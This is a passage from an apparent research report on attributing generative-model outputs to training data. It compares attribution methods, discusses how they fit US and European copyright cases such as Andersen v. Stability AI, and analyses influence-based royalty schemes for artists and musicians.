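The two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues checked for a label match, meaning that the top picture has the same style label as the output. Murata and colleagues checked whether a method could predict the effect of removing a group. They also had to combine the scores of all 5,000 pictures in a class, which they did for TRAK by adding them up, while Zhang and colleagues looked only at the highest-ranked pictures. An invented example with two styles shows how much this matters:

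| Style | Scores of its three pictures | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Cubism | 9, −5, −6 | −2 |
| Crayon | 2, 2, 1 | 5 |

If the output is cubist, these scores pass the label test, because the highest-ranked picture is cubist. But adding up the scores for each style makes crayon the most influential style. If retraining showed that removing the cubist pictures had a larger effect than removing the crayon pictures, the scores would fail the removal test.

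The studies also used different data. Zhang and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on paintings, with two or five styles to choose from. Murata and colleagues applied TRAK only to a model that takes no prompts and was trained on tiny photographs in ten classes. TRAK's success at matching labels also depends on the picture. For the cats and dogs in five styles, the picture it ranked highest had the right style in only 23.3 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent by chance.

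The two standards can give conflicting results even when the data are similar. *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) reports linear datamodeling scores for the same three methods on ArtBench subsets with two and five styles. The table lists these scores beside Zhang and colleagues' results.

| Method | Same style, two styles | LDS, two styles | Same style, five styles | LDS, five styles |
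|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 98.5% | 0.200 | 90.0% | 0.195 |
| D-TRAK | 97.8% | 0.265 | 63.0% | 0.239 |
| DAS | 99.4% | 0.323 | 96.4% | 0.328 |

With five styles, TRAK matches labels far better than D-TRAK but predicts the effects of retraining less well. DAS is best on both measures. It matches labels almost perfectly, but its LDS, which measures how well it predicts the effects of retraining, is only about 0.33. Each study trained its own models, so small differences in the table mean little.

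Park et al. and Zhang et al. both decided against using the LDS, arguing that it underestimates the influence of pictures that show a common feature. If half the people in a collection of portraits wear glasses, a random half of the collection still includes many people with glasses, and a model retrained on that half draws glasses as well as before. Each picture of a person with glasses then appears to have almost no influence.

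This is a good reason not to use the LDS to test whether a method can find glasses. But the small effect is real, because the model did not depend on any one of those pictures.

Each standard suits a different claim. If the illustrator wants to know which training pictures share output B's style, a label match is the right test, and her imitators' pictures may count as correct answers. If she claims that the model could not have produced output B without her pictures, only the effect of removing them from the training data is relevant, and that effect may be small if her imitators' work remains. A method could rank her pictures first every time without measuring that effect.

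### From prepared collections to real catalogues

GUDA needs someone to define the groups in advance, and no picture can belong to more than one. The illustrator's festival poster could count as her work or as a film poster, but not as both. To test the effect of putting pictures in the wrong group, Murata and colleagues moved 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 pictures to other classes at random, and GUDA's agreement with retraining fell from 72.7 to 67.3 percent. They did not test systematic overlap, which is harder to handle than random mistakes.

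The collection of styles also made it unusually easy to separate style from subject. Each of its 60 styles, such as crayon or cubism, has 20 pictures of each of the same 20 subjects, so leaving out one style removes no subject. In a real catalogue, the illustrator may be the only person who draws a fox in a red coat. Removing her pictures then removes both the fox and her style, and the GUDA score does not show which of the two the output depended on.

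The retraining reference also has a weakness. Murata and colleagues started each time from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had probably already been trained on many cubist paintings, and left cubism out of only the fine-tuning. The reference therefore measures what the fine-tuning pictures added, and it may greatly understate how much cubist art as a whole contributed to the model. GUDA has the same weakness because it is trained to reproduce that reference.

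Scaling GUDA to many artists would take a lot of time and storage. Unlearning 16 styles took about 27 minutes per style on one graphics card. At that rate, 10,000 artists would take about 190 days, and the developer would have to store 10,000 models. Computing B took about one second per model, so attributing a single picture would take nearly three hours. A developer could use a faster method to shortlist likely artists and run GUDA only on those, but the result would then depend on the shortlist.

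### Music

For music, separating style from subject would mean tracing the melody to one song and the sound of the recording to another. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applies unlearning to text-to-music models. According to Murata and colleagues, this work attributes outputs to individual training examples, not to groups such as an artist's catalogue. A composer therefore could not learn from a song's high score whether the model had used the tune, the arrangement or the singer's voice.

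Unlearning a generated picture or piece of music also has technical problems. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) criticises earlier unlearning methods for relying on approximations and on settings that strongly affect the result, and for giving users little control over how much the model forgets. If the model forgets too little, few training works show any effect, but if it forgets too much, it gets worse at everything, and the affected works may be unrelated to the output.

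## What courts and regulators ask to be shown

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly and showed that output B's style came from the illustrator's 200 pictures, she could not win a US copyright case on that evidence alone. She would also have to show that the developer or the model copied something that copyright protects.

### Ideas and expression

US copyright protects original works in a fixed form, such as a drawing on paper or in a file. The Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts, even when they appear in a protected work. Whoever owns the copyright in the festival poster can stop others from reproducing its particular arrangement of figures, colours and lettering, but not from painting purple skies or drawing heavy black outlines. Lawyers call this the idea-expression distinction, and it prevents the first person to paint in a new style from stopping others from using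 it.

The distinction usually leaves style unprotected. A style extends to pictures that nobody has drawn yet, while in a copyright case the court normally compares the accused picture with one existing work. Sobel cites a 2020 decision that rejected a claim to own the anime art style, and a 2001 decision that copyright did not cover a candle company's practice of running photographs to the edge of its labels.

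Even so, Sobel considers the slogan "You can't copyright style" meaningless at best and probably wrong. "Style" can mean anything from a whole genre to a very specific combination of choices, and a combination can be protected even if anyone is free to use each choice in it. He also notes that courts regularly find protected expression in several works taken together, so a claim need not always rest on a single picture. On this view, the fox in a red coat that appears in 60 of the illustrator's pictures might be protected.

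A 1987 case over a film poster gives Sobel's position some support. Columbia Pictures had advertised *Moscow on the Hudson* with a picture much like Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the world seen from Manhattan. A New York federal court found infringement and gave weight to the similar style, which it called an ingredient of expression. But the poster also shared specific details with the cover, so the case does not show that similar style alone is enough for infringement.

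The test for infringement is substantial similarity. Judges have to break two pictures into elements, set aside the unprotected ones, and also respond to the pictures as a whole. Sobel considers these demands almost impossible to reconcile, especially for style, which is hard to break into elements. Image generators make the problem worse because they learn kinds of likeness that people can see but struggle to describe. He thinks the legal outcome depends on which features a model reproduces, regardless of whether it copies mechanically, like a "collage machine", or by learning.

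The opposing view is that image generators take only style, and that style should stay free. Sobel says he is describing what courts do, not what they should do, and accepts that there are powerful arguments for narrower protection. One is that artists share styles. If Monet had owned his, he might have been able to sue Sisley. The case for protection is stronger when the combination of features is narrow and rare in other artists' work. How narrow it must be is a legal judgement that can't be read off a resemblance score or an influence score.

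### Copying during training

A developer that downloads a picture for training makes a copy of it. To bring a claim over that copy, an illustrator has to show that she owns a valid copyright and that the developer copied the work. A dataset list or a download log would be good evidence of the copying. She doesn't have to show that the picture measurably influenced the model, because this claim concerns only the copy made by downloading it.

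Ten artists have sued Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely refused to dismiss their copyright claims in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they make a plausible case, so the order does not establish that anyone infringed.

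The artists allege that LAION, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, lists web addresses rather than pictures, so anyone training on it must first download copies. Midjourney argued that the artists should have to identify each registered work it had trained on. Judge William Orrick did not require this so early in the case, given the size of the datasets.

European copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright lawsuits, lists a regional court ruling that a nonprofit's training dataset fell within the exception. Where this exception applies, proof that a developer copied a work may not be enough to establish liability.

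### A copy inside the model

If a model contains a copy of a picture, distributing the model may mean distributing the picture. Showing this requires evidence that the model memorised the picture, and the clearest proof is a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. A high influence score would not be enough, since a picture can influence a model without being recoverable from it.

The artists in *Andersen* rely partly on a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. They also cite *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which the order calls the Carlini study, as evidence that Stable Diffusion can output stored training images. DeviantArt points out that the study found only 109 near copies after a search among the 350,000 most duplicated images. Judge Orrick declined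 to settle the dispute before the parties had presented evidence. He allowed the claim to proceed even if the works exist in the model only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations".

Neither reading of the study shows whether the model stored a particular plaintiff's picture. Extracting the festival poster would be strong evidence that the model stored that poster, but not the illustrator's other 199 pictures. The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar approach in its 2025 report on training, focusing on whether the parameters retain substantial protected expression from the works at issue.

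Courts in Munich and London reached different results in November 2025. The Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had returned recognisable lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of them. It held that the text and data mining exception did not cover these copies and that OpenAI, rather than the user, was responsible for the outputs. The decision could still be appealed.

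In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over its photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an infringing copy in the form of the model. The High Court rejected this claim because it found that the model's parameters did not store or reproduce Getty's works, although Getty won a limited trade mark claim over watermarks in some outputs. The evidence in the GEMA case was different, since anyone could read the song lyrics in the outputs. The two courts also applied different laws, so their rulings do not strictly contradict each other.

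### A substantially similar output

In a claim over an output, the illustrator must show both that the output derives from her work and that it is substantially similar to the work's protected expression. Without direct evidence of copying, plaintiffs usually argue that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence. Attribution could help show that the output derives from her work, but substantial similarity depends on comparing the two works.

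A case about novels shows how little the first part can matter. Lynne Freeman sued the author Tracy Wolff, and the court assumed both access and telling similarities in Freeman's favour, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026). The 157-page *Wolff judgment* (2026) still found for the defendants, on substantial similarity alone. A perfect attribution method would not have changed this result, because it would only have proved what the court had already assumed.

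Robert Santora alleged that the publisher Hachette used AI to produce covers for the novelist Sandra Brown that closely mimicked his earlier designs, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI*. In July 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed his claims because he had not shown substantial similarity, Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports. Romance covers share many conventions, such as dramatic lighting and flowing fabric, so a general likeness between two of them is weak evidence of copying.

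In *EVOX v. Stability AI*, EVOX says that LAION included about 104,000 of its car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarises the three companies' motions, filed on 12 October 2026. Stability argues that the output claim seeks to protect only a photographic "look", consisting of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. It also argues that users generate the outputs, that training was fair use and that EVOX sued too late. The hearing is scheduled for 11 January 2027.

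An EVOX output would be style imitation if it shared only those three features with the photographs, and content copying if it reproduced the reflections and framing of one particular photograph. In the second case, a search of the 104,000 pictures could find the source. Evidence could therefore test the motion's description of the outputs, but finding out which EVOX photographs had the most influence would not test it.

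AI Law Wiki's *Judge Thompson Denies Most of Stability AI Motion to Dismiss* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in California also let most of Getty's claims proceed past the motion to dismiss, including the allegation that Stable Diffusion produces modified versions of Getty's images.

Judges in text cases have been willing to consider features close to style. In a suit by authors including George R. R. Martin, the court found that ChatGPT outputs had incorporated plot, characters, themes and tone, according to Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits Are Coming*. Judge Sidney Stein thought a reasonable jury could find the outputs substantially similar, but Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* notes that he took no view on fair use. In a case against the AI company Cohere, news publishers alleged that summaries followed their phrasing, structure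 and stylistic choices. Naraghi's *Courts Decline to Short-Circuit AI Copyright Claims* explains that the court let the claim proceed and declined to adopt rigid numerical thresholds.

In both cases the stylistic features came with others that copyright more clearly protects, and neither ruling suggests that tone alone would be enough. Given the refusal to set numerical thresholds, a CSD score of 0.8 or a run of 50 matching tokens could inform a court's judgement but would not decide it.

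A missing signature rarely supports a separate claim. US law forbids removing copyright information such as a signature or watermark. Orrick dismissed the artists' claim under this rule because they had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works, though he acknowledged that courts disagreed about whether the copy must be identical. On his reading, output B could not break the rule, because it is a new picture that never carried the illustrator's signature.

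### Harm to the market from imitations

US law permits some unauthorised copying as fair use. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. Harm from imitations matters mainly as an argument against a developer's claim that training was fair use.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for developers on training, for different reasons. Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use but let the claim over pirated copies proceed towards trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). Anthropic later settled. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not presented adequate evidence of harm. He warned that the ruling did not establish that Meta's use was lawful, according to Publishers Weekly's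 *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*.

Chhabria thought that authors with better evidence would often win. Copyright Alliance's *ICYMI* quotes his concern about a "potentially endless stream of competing works" that could harm the market for the books used in training. This market dilution theory could cover style imitation, because the competing works need not resemble any particular book. The Copyright Office's report accepted a similar theory and recognised that stylistic imitation can hurt a creator's market even when no output is substantially similar to a work. The report, which does not bind the courts, also concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not.

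Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) objects that market dilution bypasses the substantial similarity test, so an author could use copyright to suppress competition from works that copy nothing the law protects. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the New York litigation against OpenAI, that individual copyrights are a poor fit for a speculative harm to creators as a group, though he allows that some indirect substitution might count. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the plaintiffs, argues that training does not serve a transformative purpose and that it harms existing licensing markets. The parties' last briefs on fair use were due on 6 November 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

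The first US appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use went against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against ROSS, which had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that ROSS had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS has said it intends to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court* (2026).

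The ruling only partly helps the illustrator. A model that takes her commissions competes with her. But ROSS copied one direct rival's material, while an image generator draws on millions of people's works. Authors Alliance also thinks, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

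To prove harm from imitation, the illustrator would first have to show that she lost commissions because of it. Suppose her commissions fell from 40 a year to 28 after the model came out, while those of similar illustrators whom nobody imitates fell from 40 to 34. A court might then connect six of her 12 lost commissions with the imitations. She would also have to show that the model could imitate her because it had trained on her work. In the earlier example, removing her pictures lowered the score for output B only from 60 to 50, because her imitators' work remained in the training data. The developer could argue that she would have lost most of the six commissions even if the model had not trained on her pictures.

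She could reply by citing *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that courts must also consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. The relevant comparison may then be with a model trained without any unlicensed pictures, including those by her imitators, and an influence score for her catalogue alone would not provide that comparison.

How a court categorizes a model's outputs may also matter. Music publishers allege that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replies that training is fair use and that users cause any lyric outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). At a hearing in October 2026, the judge suggested that "mash-up"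 lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Software that separates near copies from new lyrics would help such a court, even if it could not measure influence.

### Artists' names and trade dress

An artist can bring a claim over the use of her name without relying on copyright. For false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, she must show that the use is likely to mislead consumers about whether she approves of a product. Surveys and advertisements can provide the evidence. Attribution is largely irrelevant, because a company could mislead people by promoting its product with her name even if none of her work were in the training data.

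In *Andersen*, five artists bring this claim against Midjourney. Its chief executive, David Holz, posted a list of about 4,700 artists on the chat platform Discord and promoted it as a list of styles the product could produce. The artists also allege that Midjourney's online showcase displayed pictures that users had made with the artists' names. Midjourney responds that a list of names does not imply endorsement, and that Holz had said the names came from Wikipedia and the card game Magic: The Gathering. Orrick let the claim proceed and deferred the question of whether a reasonable consumer would be misled until there was more evidence.

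The same five artists claim trade dress, which is a distinctive look that buyers associate with one source. They have to define the look in concrete terms and show that it does not merely serve a practical function and that buyers associate it with them. Julia Kaye, for example, describes three-panel black-and-white comics, loosely inked with a thin pen of fixed width, each showing a small moment from her life.

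This is the closest US law comes to a claim over style itself. Orrick agreed that nobody can protect "simple, cartoony drawings" in general, but he considered the listed features together with Midjourney's use of the artists' names and the allegation that CLIP works as a database of their trade dress. He also acknowledged a leading treatise's view that courts have almost always refused trademark protection for an artist's style. He let the claim proceed because he wanted a full record before deciding it.

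A style classifier might show that Kaye's features are rare among other artists, but showing that buyers recognise them as hers would take a survey of people who buy comics. Attribution might help prove that Midjourney had learned the look from her work, but confusion among buyers would still be the central issue.

The artists also tried to challenge style imitation through an unjust enrichment claim, which they said concerned the models' ability to mimic them and trade on their reputations. But their complaint had described the use of their works, which federal copyright law already covers, so Orrick dismissed the claim and gave them a last chance to restate it.

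### What developers have to disclose

Many of these claims require evidence that only the developer has. The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. The duty took effect in August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, developers must list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not individual works. The illustrator might learn from a summary that a developer had collected pictures from her portfolio site, but not whether hers were among them, or anything about influence.

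Brando's study for the European Parliament concludes that current generative models offer no reliable way to trace an output to its sources or measure their influence. It describes influence functions and tests for whether a work was in the training data as proofs of concept that are not ready for large models. It also warns that similarity measures lack dependable thresholds for originality, because the distance between two works' numerical representations does not always match how similar the works look to people.

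The evidence supports this conclusion for style imitation in large image generators, but it is too broad for near duplicates and for some models fine-tuned under controlled conditions. Brando recommends building tracing systems, setting common standards and auditing models in cooperation with rights holders, and gives developers particular responsibility for this work because they control the systems.

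### Testing a closed model

Without the parameters or the training data, the illustrator can only prompt the model and compare its outputs with her work. That may be enough to prove that the model stored the festival poster, or that an output is substantially similar to one of her pictures. To estimate influence, she would usually need the parameters and the training set, plus the records of the training run for the most accurate methods. A developer that has deleted those records could not use those methods even if a court ordered it.

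In a US lawsuit, the realistic way to examine a company's confidential material is through disclosure under court supervision. A judge can order the company to let the other side's experts inspect the material and forbid them to share it. The artists in *Andersen* alleged that even Stable Diffusion is not fully open, because the public cannot inspect some components, including files of weights. Judge Orrick accepted this as a reason not to make the artists identify at the outset where the model stored their works.

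The developer could run the test itself, but it would then choose the method, the shortlist of works and the number of retrained models in a case about its own liability. An expert for the artists would have the opposite incentive. A neutral expert with access to the same files could repeat both sides' tests. Retraining a large model many times would probably cost too much, so the parties might first have to agree on a smaller experiment and on what they could conclude from it about the full model.

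### Error rates and outside checks

US federal judges decide whether expert evidence is admissible. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, the method is reliable and the expert has applied it reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed considerations such as whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and its known or potential error rate. For an attribution method, a judge would want to know how often it names an artist whose work had no meaningful influence. The rank correlations and top-ten scores in attribution research do not measure that error rate.

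The false positive rate has to be very low if the method searches a long list. Suppose an expert tests all 4,700 artists on a list like Midjourney's for their influence on one output, and 20 of them had a meaningful influence. The method detects 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 artists with influence | 18 | 2 |
| 4,680 artists without influence | 234 | 4,446 |

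Only 18 of the 252 flagged artists, or about 7 percent, had any meaningful influence. A civil claim generally has to be proved more likely true than not. For most of the flags to be right, the method would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.4 percent of the artists without meaningful influence.

The same test is much more useful when other evidence already points to one artist. If the prompt named the illustrator and the court put the chance that her work had mattered at 50 percent, a positive result would raise it to about 95 percent. An expert should therefore explain whether the artist was identified before the test or found through a search.

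A method with a low average error rate can also fail often on the hardest cases. It might almost never confuse the illustrator with a landscape photographer but often confuse her with her 20 imitators. The court would need the error rate for artists who work in similar styles, measured on a model of similar type and scale to the one in dispute. Most published results come from small models or fine-tuning.

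An outside team could measure how often the method wrongly flags artists by including some whose work the developer had never used, without telling the people running the test which ones they were. Even if the method flagged none of them, the team would need about 750 such artists to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 0.4 percent. The team should also set the cut-off for a positive result in advance and repeat the test on models trained with different random seeds, so that neither side can present only the run that favours it.

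*Andersen* may be an early test of such evidence. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the deadlines as 8 December 2026 for opening expert reports and 12 April 2027 for questioning the experts. The hearing on whether the claims can go to trial, and whether the artists can sue on behalf of others, is due on 29 September 2027. Orrick wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays.

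## Paying creators by measured influence

A developer can agree to pay the illustrator for output B whether or not a court would order it, and the two can accept less certainty than a judge would want. Researchers have designed methods for such payments, and companies and collecting societies have begun to announce schemes.

### From a score to a payment

Suppose an image service earns $1 million in a month from 20 million pictures and has agreed to put 20 percent of that into a pool for creators. The pool holds $200,000, or one cent per picture. For each picture, an attribution method scores the influence of the training works, and a payment rule divides the cent according to those scores.

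The contract has to specify whether the service pays by individual picture or by each person's whole catalogue. Suppose each of the illustrator's 200 pictures scores 0.05 for output B, while 30 sports photographs by 30 different people score 0.3 each. If the service pays for the ten highest-scoring pictures, the whole cent goes to photographers. If it adds up the scores in each person's catalogue, the illustrator's total is 10, far higher than any photographer's.

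A cut-off such as the top ten saves the service from sending millions of people a tiny fraction of a cent each. It also leaves out low scores, which may be mostly noise. The service can then split the money among the remaining works equally, in proportion to their scores, or by rank, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The table shows the result for three works.

| Score | Equal split | In proportion to score | By rank |
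|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.3% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 10.0% | 18.2% |

Splitting payment equally or by rank requires only a correct ranking of the works. Splitting it in proportion to influence also requires correct estimates of how much influence each work had, which most attribution research does not test.

### A royalty model for music

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, base their design on YouTube's Content ID. That system compares the sound in uploaded videos with registered music and sends a matching video's revenue to the music's owner. It can measure how long a song plays in a video. No training song literally plays in a generated one, so Deng and colleagues measure influence instead. Their method has four steps:

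1. The platform pools its income from subscriptions, advertisements, licences and custom compositions.
2. For each generated song, it estimates how much less likely the model would have been to produce the song without each training piece.
3. It multiplies these scores by how much people used the generated song, for example the number of streams.
4. It divides the pool among the owners of the training pieces.

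The score in the second step is the leave-one-out influence on the logarithm of the song's probability. The log-probability of a sequence of notes is the sum of the log-probabilities of each note given the earlier ones, so a training piece's influence on an excerpt is the sum of its influences on the excerpt's notes. If a customer licenses only ten seconds of a generated song, the platform can add up the scores for the notes in those ten seconds. However, the combined influence of several training pieces need not equal the sum of their individual influences.

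Deng and colleagues tested the scores on two models that generate notes rather than sound. One was trained on 5,000 extracts of mostly classical piano music, and the other on 28,000 extracts from users' transcriptions of pop songs. The researchers retrained the models without random subsets of the data and compared the effects with those the scores had estimated. LoGra's rank correlation was 0.354 on the piano music and 0.410 on the pop songs. TRAK's was 0.301 and 0.366.

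Three measures of musical similarity had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.068 with the results of retraining on the pop songs. Similarity did match estimated influence for the few most influential pieces. Among the rest, the researchers found pieces that sounded unlike a generated song but scored highly for influence, and removing such pieces made the model less likely to produce that song. A scheme that paid creators for similarity would fail to pay the owners of these pieces.

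The researchers then simulated payments for 500 generated pop songs, using different cut-offs and payment rules. The table gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every training piece earns the same and close to 1 if a few earn everything.

| Pieces paid per generated song | Equal split | Proportional | By rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.864 | 0.876 | 0.914 |
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.704 |
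| 500 | 0.262 | 0.311 | 0.563 |

Deng and colleagues describe the cut-off and the rule as settings that a platform can adjust to spread income more widely. With 500 pieces paid per song, the top 1 percent of pieces earn 2.6 percent of the money under an equal split and 10.8 percent under the split by rank.

However, most of the decrease down the first column comes from the size of the simulation. If the platform pays one piece for each of 500 songs, at least 27,500 of the 28,000 pieces must earn nothing. Equal payments to pieces picked at random would give coefficients of about 0.98, 0.85, 0.41 and 0.19. A real service with millions of generated songs would spread payments more widely, even with a strict cut-off. Each piece is also counted as a separate earner, so the figures do not show how income would be divided among artists or labels, some of whom own thousands of pieces.

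### Dividing revenue by the Shapley value

Leave-one-out scores give little to creators whose works can replace one another. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, therefore divide revenue by the Shapley value, which averages a creator's contribution over every order in which the creators could join. The value of a group of owners S for an output x is

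v(S) = log [ p(x; model trained with the works of S) / p(x; baseline model) ]

The baseline might have trained only on works in the public domain. With logarithms to base 2, the value is in bits. If one artist's works make a picture eight times as likely, they add 3 bits, and if another's then double its probability, they add 1 bit. Supposing that the order of joining makes no difference, the first artist receives three-quarters of the royalty and the second a quarter. In general,

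royalty share of owner i = Shapley value of i / sum of all owners' Shapley values

Negative values count as zero, so nobody has to pay for having made an output less likely.

The choice of baseline can change royalty shares substantially. In the earlier example with the photographer, the illustrator and the imitator, the illustrator's share of the royalty for output B would rise from 18 to 56 percent if the photographs were in the public domain and therefore part of the baseline.

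The developer would normally keep part of the revenue. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating this share by treating the developer as another contributor, without whom any group of contributors is worth nothing. If the owners' contributions simply add up, the developer's Shapley value is half the total. It rises to four-fifths if four owners have nearly identical works and any one of them would be enough, because the developer keeps more when creators are easier to replace.

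For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on WikiArt paintings, excluding those by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and then trained it on different combinations of those four painters' work. Averaged over 20 pictures, the painter whose style was imitated received the highest share. When a prompt combined styles, the painters named in it received the larger shares. Tests with the logos of four brands gave similar results.

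One test used five text collections to represent copyright owners. For a passage written as a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest Shapley value, and a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value.

These results show that the shares go to the expected owners, but not whether the amounts are right. The baseline model, Stable Diffusion, had already learned to imitate Van Gogh and Monet in its original training, so the experiment measured only what the extra paintings added.

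Dividing by the sum also removes information about the owners' total contribution. When the model generated Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which none of the four brands' owners had supplied, the shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable because it favours no one. But each owner would still be paid for a logo that had no direct connection to their work. The illustrator might likewise earn as much from output C, the bowl of apples, as from a picture in her style. A scheme could prevent this by paying out less when the total contribution is small.

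Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the log-likelihood is only a proxy for the unknown revenue a group of works would have earned. They expect the method to work best with a handful of owners, because the number of models doubles with each additional owner. For a busy service, they propose calculating shares for a random sample of outputs and applying the average shares to the day's income. The estimate is unbiased if the price of an output is unrelated to how its royalty is divided.

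### When a fixed fee is better than a royalty

Both designs pay out on the scores as if they were correct. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, ask how a contract should change when the scores are noisy. They model a music platform that licenses whole catalogues, where a creator may be an artist or a label, and pays each one

payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × measured score × revenue

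A noisy score makes the payment vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the creator's music. The model assumes that creators dislike this variation and value a contract at

expected payment − (risk aversion / 2) × variance of the payment

The central quantity is informativeness, which measures how well the score tracks the creator's true contribution:

informativeness = covariance(measured score, true contribution) / variance(measured score)

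This is the slope of a line fitted to the data. If scores that are one point higher go with true contributions that are half a point higher on average, informativeness is 0.5. When the score is the true contribution plus independent noise, it runs from 0 to 1 and equals

informativeness = SNR / (1 + SNR)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the noise. The recommended contract then follows a simple rule:

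royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion

with the result limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a creator has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05 and a risk aversion of 2. Informativeness is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, and the royalty rate is half of that, about 2.4 percent. With perfect attribution the rate would be 50 percent. The derivation measures scores from their average, so if the creator's score in one month is worth $10,000 more than usual, the royalty adds about $240 to the payment.

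The rule balances tying payment to true contribution against exposing the creator to risk. Raising the royalty rate r increases both. In the model, the benefit is r × informativeness × variance, and the loss from risk is (risk aversion / 2) × r² × variance. The benefit minus the loss is greatest when r equals informativeness divided by risk aversion.

The benefit in this calculation is an added assumption. Zhang and colleagues prove that a platform interested only in profit would always choose a fixed fee, even with perfect attribution. A royalty makes the creator's income less certain, so the platform has to raise the fixed fee to get the creator to sign, and gains nothing in return. Royalties enter the model only if the platform, an auditor or a regulator wants payments to follow contributions, apart from any effect on profit.

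### How informative current scores are

Zhang and colleagues measured informativeness in two settings. For audio, they fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a diffusion model, on 475 tracks from 22 artists who released their music under Creative Commons licences. They repeated the fine-tuning 22 times, leaving out a different artist's catalogue each time. They took a catalogue's true contribution to an output to be how much the model's loss on that output rose when the catalogue was left out. They compared these contributions with the scores from EK-FAC and D-TRAK for 200 generated clips.

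| Measure | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with retraining | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average linear correlation with retraining | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Typical size of the score for a true contribution of 1 | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Artists whose scores fell as their true contribution rose | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Artists with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The researchers treat a ratio of 1 as roughly the point at which royalties become better than a fixed fee. Only one artist, a classical musician with 31 tracks, passed it, and only under D-TRAK. That artist should receive mainly royalties if risk aversion is 1 or lower, but not if it is 2. D-TRAK therefore makes this artist the best candidate for royalties, but the artist's EK-FAC scores ran in the wrong direction, so royalties based on them would fall whenever the music mattered more.

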